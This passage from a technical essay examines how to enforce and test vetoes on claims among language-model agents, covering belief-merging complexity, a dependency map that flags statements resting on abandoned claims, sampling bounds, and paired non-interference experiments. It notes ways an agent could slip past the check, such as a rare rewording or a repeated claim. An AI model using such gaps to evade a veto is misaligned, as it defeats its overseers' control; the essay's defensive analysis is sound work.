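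In their example, robots with neighbourhoods of 25 choose between two sites, one twice as good as the other. The program took about five seconds to build the model and confirm that the swarm always settles on the better site. But the published definitions allow every robot to start by preferring the worse site, in which case no robot could ever meet a majority for the better one. The result presumably needs a restriction on the starting opinions.

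Kouvaros and Lomuscio's method also follows the average outcome of each step, so unlikely runs may behave differently. Their robots are all identical, which rules out a checksum agent with special authority. The method is less necessary for a veto record, because the Isabelle proofs already cover any number of machines. It would be more useful for studying how agents influence one another outside the record.

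### How long a check can take

A program can check almost instantly whether a claim's key is in V, even when the record is large. Working out what merged beliefs imply can take far longer. The distance-based merge described earlier selects the possible worlds that require the fewest changes to the agents' beliefs. With 100 basic claims, there are 2¹⁰⁰ worlds, too many to list.

A program can instead use a solver to check whether any permitted world has a total distance of at most k. This is an NP question, meaning that a "yes" can be verified quickly from an example, but no known method finds such examples quickly in every case. With five agents and 100 basic claims, the total lies between 0 and 500, so the program can find the lowest total in at most nine checks by halving the range each time. It then uses a tenth check to see whether any permitted world with that total makes the claim false.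 If none does, the merged beliefs imply the claim.

Schwind and colleagues prove that deciding whether a belief can become a network's consensus is in P^NP, the class of problems that a program can solve in polynomial time if it can get answers to NP questions. They also cite a proof that working out what an agent believes after a series of revisions is P^NP-complete in general, which means it is as hard as any problem in that class. According to Konieczny and Pino Pérez, rules that choose among maximal consistent subsets are often even harder to compute.

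These results describe the worst case, and solvers handle many practical problems quickly. Still, a designer can't promise that every check will finish before an agent needs to act. With a time limit in seconds, a fast machine might finish a check and admit a claim that a slow machine leaves out. Limiting the number of solver steps instead avoids this if every machine runs the same solver.

The system can also do the hard reasoning once, when a veto arrives, and store the resulting nogoods, which are sets of claims that cannot all be true. Reading them is then quick. The cautious rule admits only claims that appear in every maximal consistent subset, so it drops a claim exactly when the claim belongs to a nogood whose other members don't contain a nogood. Checking claims this way works only if the list of nogoods is complete.

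### Tracking what a statement rests on

*Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a fast check of whether an agent's next statement rests on a premise the conversation has abandoned. A language model, called the interpreter, translates each utterance into one or more of eight operations, such as observing, hypothesising or revising. An ordinary program then updates a map that records what each claim rests on and whether it is active, weakened, abandoned or resolved.

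A statement is grounded if its own entry and every entry it rests on, directly or indirectly, are active or resolved. Suppose "last week's copy can go" rests on "the 3 March backup completed", which rests on "the log has an end marker". Because of the checksum agent's report, the interpreter marks the backup claim as abandoned. When an agent next says that last week's copy can go, the program follows the links, finds the abandoned claim and flags the statement. The check takes time proportional to the size of the map and doesn't call a language model.

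He and colleagues prove that the check accepts a statement exactly when everything recorded beneath it is in good standing. They also prove that the program can list exactly the entries that depend on a withdrawn one. In 64 test cases, following the links one step found the complete list in 13, while following them to the end found it in all 64.

The proofs take the map as given. They assume that the program has matched the statement to the right entry, and that an attacker can choose the statement but can't alter the conversation record or the map. If the interpreter misses a link, a statement can pass even though it rests on an abandoned claim.

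The interpreter's error rate depends on the text. In a benchmark of logic problems with changing premises, GPT-4o registered 4,355 of the 4,361 removals that affected the conclusion. In a scripted conversation among three engineers, the best of four models chose exactly the right operations for only 63 percent of the turns. On the four turns that changed a claim's standing or the set of topics, no model got more than half exactly right. The conversation figures are rough because it had only 13 turns.

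The map also improved answers when He and colleagues used it to select evidence for five language models. On single-step questions about facts that had changed, accuracy was 94 to 98 percent, compared with 46 to 95 percent for ordinary retrieval. These tests measure how well models answer from better evidence, not how often the check stops a bad statement.

One weakness of the design as a veto is that an abandoned claim can return. The original entry stays abandoned, but if a log reader repeats the claim, the repetition gets a new entry with its own support, and a statement that rests on the new entry can pass. Similarly, retracting a claim by ID in StateFuse does not retract a new copy of it.

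The check can also be too strict, because it requires all of a claim's recorded support to be in good standing. Suppose "the backup completed" rests on both a log entry and a successful restore. If someone withdraws the log entry, the check flags the claim, although the restore would be enough to justify it. When an agent is about to delete a file, wrongly flagging the claim is probably better than wrongly accepting it.

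### What a clean test can show

Verifying a language model is very difficult, which is partly why He and colleagues check the map instead. They cite a 2026 result about one simplified class of transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Deciding whether such a network accepts any input at all is EXPSPACE-complete, which means the memory needed can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

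Nobody has a formal definition of "means the same" that a matching program could be proved to satisfy, so a faster method wouldn't solve the whole problem. For free text, a designer can only test samples and estimate how often the system fails.

Suppose a matching program handles 300 independently chosen restatements of vetoed claims without an error. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5 percent when p is about 1 percent, so the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 percent. For n trials without a failure, the bound is roughly 3/n, so a bound of 0.1 percent requires about 3,000 such trials. One failure in 300 trials would raise the bound from about 1 percent to about 1.6 percent.

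The trials have to be independent. If the 300 sentences are 30 rewordings of each of ten claims, and all the rewordings of a claim succeed or fail together, the designer has only ten trials and the upper bound is about 26 percent.

The bound also applies only to sentences drawn in the same way as the sample. Suppose one rewording in 10,000 escapes the matching program. A random test of 300 rewordings would miss the problem 97 percent of the time, but an agent that found such a rewording could use it to evade the veto every time. Hiring people to attack the system can reveal such weaknesses, but if they find nothing, a better attacker might still succeed.

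Errors also add up across steps. If the system recognises 95 percent of restatements and 98 percent of the agent's answers comply with the veto, both steps work in about 93 percent of cases (0.95 × 0.98), assuming the two are independent. If they are not, the figure still lies between 93 and 95 percent. A bigger concern is that the 98 percent may come from easier questions than agents face in practice.

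Testing each step separately leaves more doubt about the overall failure rate than testing the whole chain. Suppose the three steps that involve language each pass 300 trials without a failure. For 95 percent confidence in all three results at once, the upper bound on each step's failure rate is about 1.4 percent, so the chain as a whole could fail up to about 4 percent of the time. If the whole chain passes 300 trials without a failure, the bound is 1 percent. It therefore makes sense to measure the overall failure rate with end-to-end tests and to test the steps separately to find the cause of any failures.

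### Testing for non-interference

An end-to-end test needs a definition of success. Computer security has a suitable one, called non-interference, which requires that secret inputs have no effect on what an outsider can observe. For a veto, it means that the agent's outputs have the same distribution whether or not anyone ever submitted the vetoed claim b. For every possible output y,

P(y, if b was submitted) = P(y, if b was never submitted),

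with everything else the same, including the veto.

Part of enforcement can be proved. If b is in the veto set V, adding b to the record C doesn't change the admitted set, because (C ∪ {b}) \ V = C \ V. If an agent sees only text that a fixed program builds from the admitted set, it gets the same input whether or not b is in the record. Its outputs therefore have the same distribution however the language model works.

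But b can also reach a real agent through its notes, its earlier context or conclusions already drawn from b, and even a line saying "one claim hidden" could give something away. A paired experiment can test all these routes together:

1. Set up two identical copies of the whole system, including the agents' notes and tasks.
2. In one copy, have a log reader submit b. In the other, have it submit an irrelevant claim of similar length.
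3. Record the same veto on b in both copies, and wait until every agent has received it.
4. Give both copies a task on which b would matter, such as freeing disk space when last week's backup is the largest file.
5. Record a result chosen in advance, such as whether the agent deletes that backup.
6. Repeat with many different claims and tasks.

The designer should also run cases in which b is submitted and nobody vetoes it. If agents rarely delete the old backup even then, the task is a poor test of whether b influences them.

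Language models vary from run to run, so some pairs will differ by chance. Suppose the two copies behave differently in 12 of 300 pairs. In 10 of these, only the agent in the copy with b deletes the backup, and in the other 2, only the agent in the copy without b does. If b had no influence, each direction would be equally likely, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 4 percent of the time. This calculation is the exact McNemar test, which He and colleagues also use to compare their system with retrieval. The result suggests that b still has some influence, raising the deletion rate by about 2.7 percentage points.

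An even split of 6 and 6 would not prove non-interference. With 300 pairs, the margin of error would be about 2.3 percentage points either way, so a smaller effect could go unnoticed. The designer should decide beforehand how large an effect is tolerable and run enough pairs to rule out anything larger. The agent might also leave the file alone but mention b in a report, which the experiment would not detect unless it also measured mentions of b.

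The experiment's main limitation is that it can miss an agent's reliance on something it already knew. Suppose the model learned b, "this backup tool verifies every file it writes", in training. Agents in both copies may then rely on b equally often, and the experiment would show no difference. The same happens if agents can infer b from admitted claims, or if the veto notice quotes b and so puts it in both views.

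Testing with invented facts shows whether submitted claims leak through, because the model can't have learned those facts in training. For claims the model may already know, the designer needs a separate experiment that compares agents' behaviour with and without the veto. If the agents delete last week's copy equally often either way, the veto isn't protecting it, even if the system passes the non-interference test.
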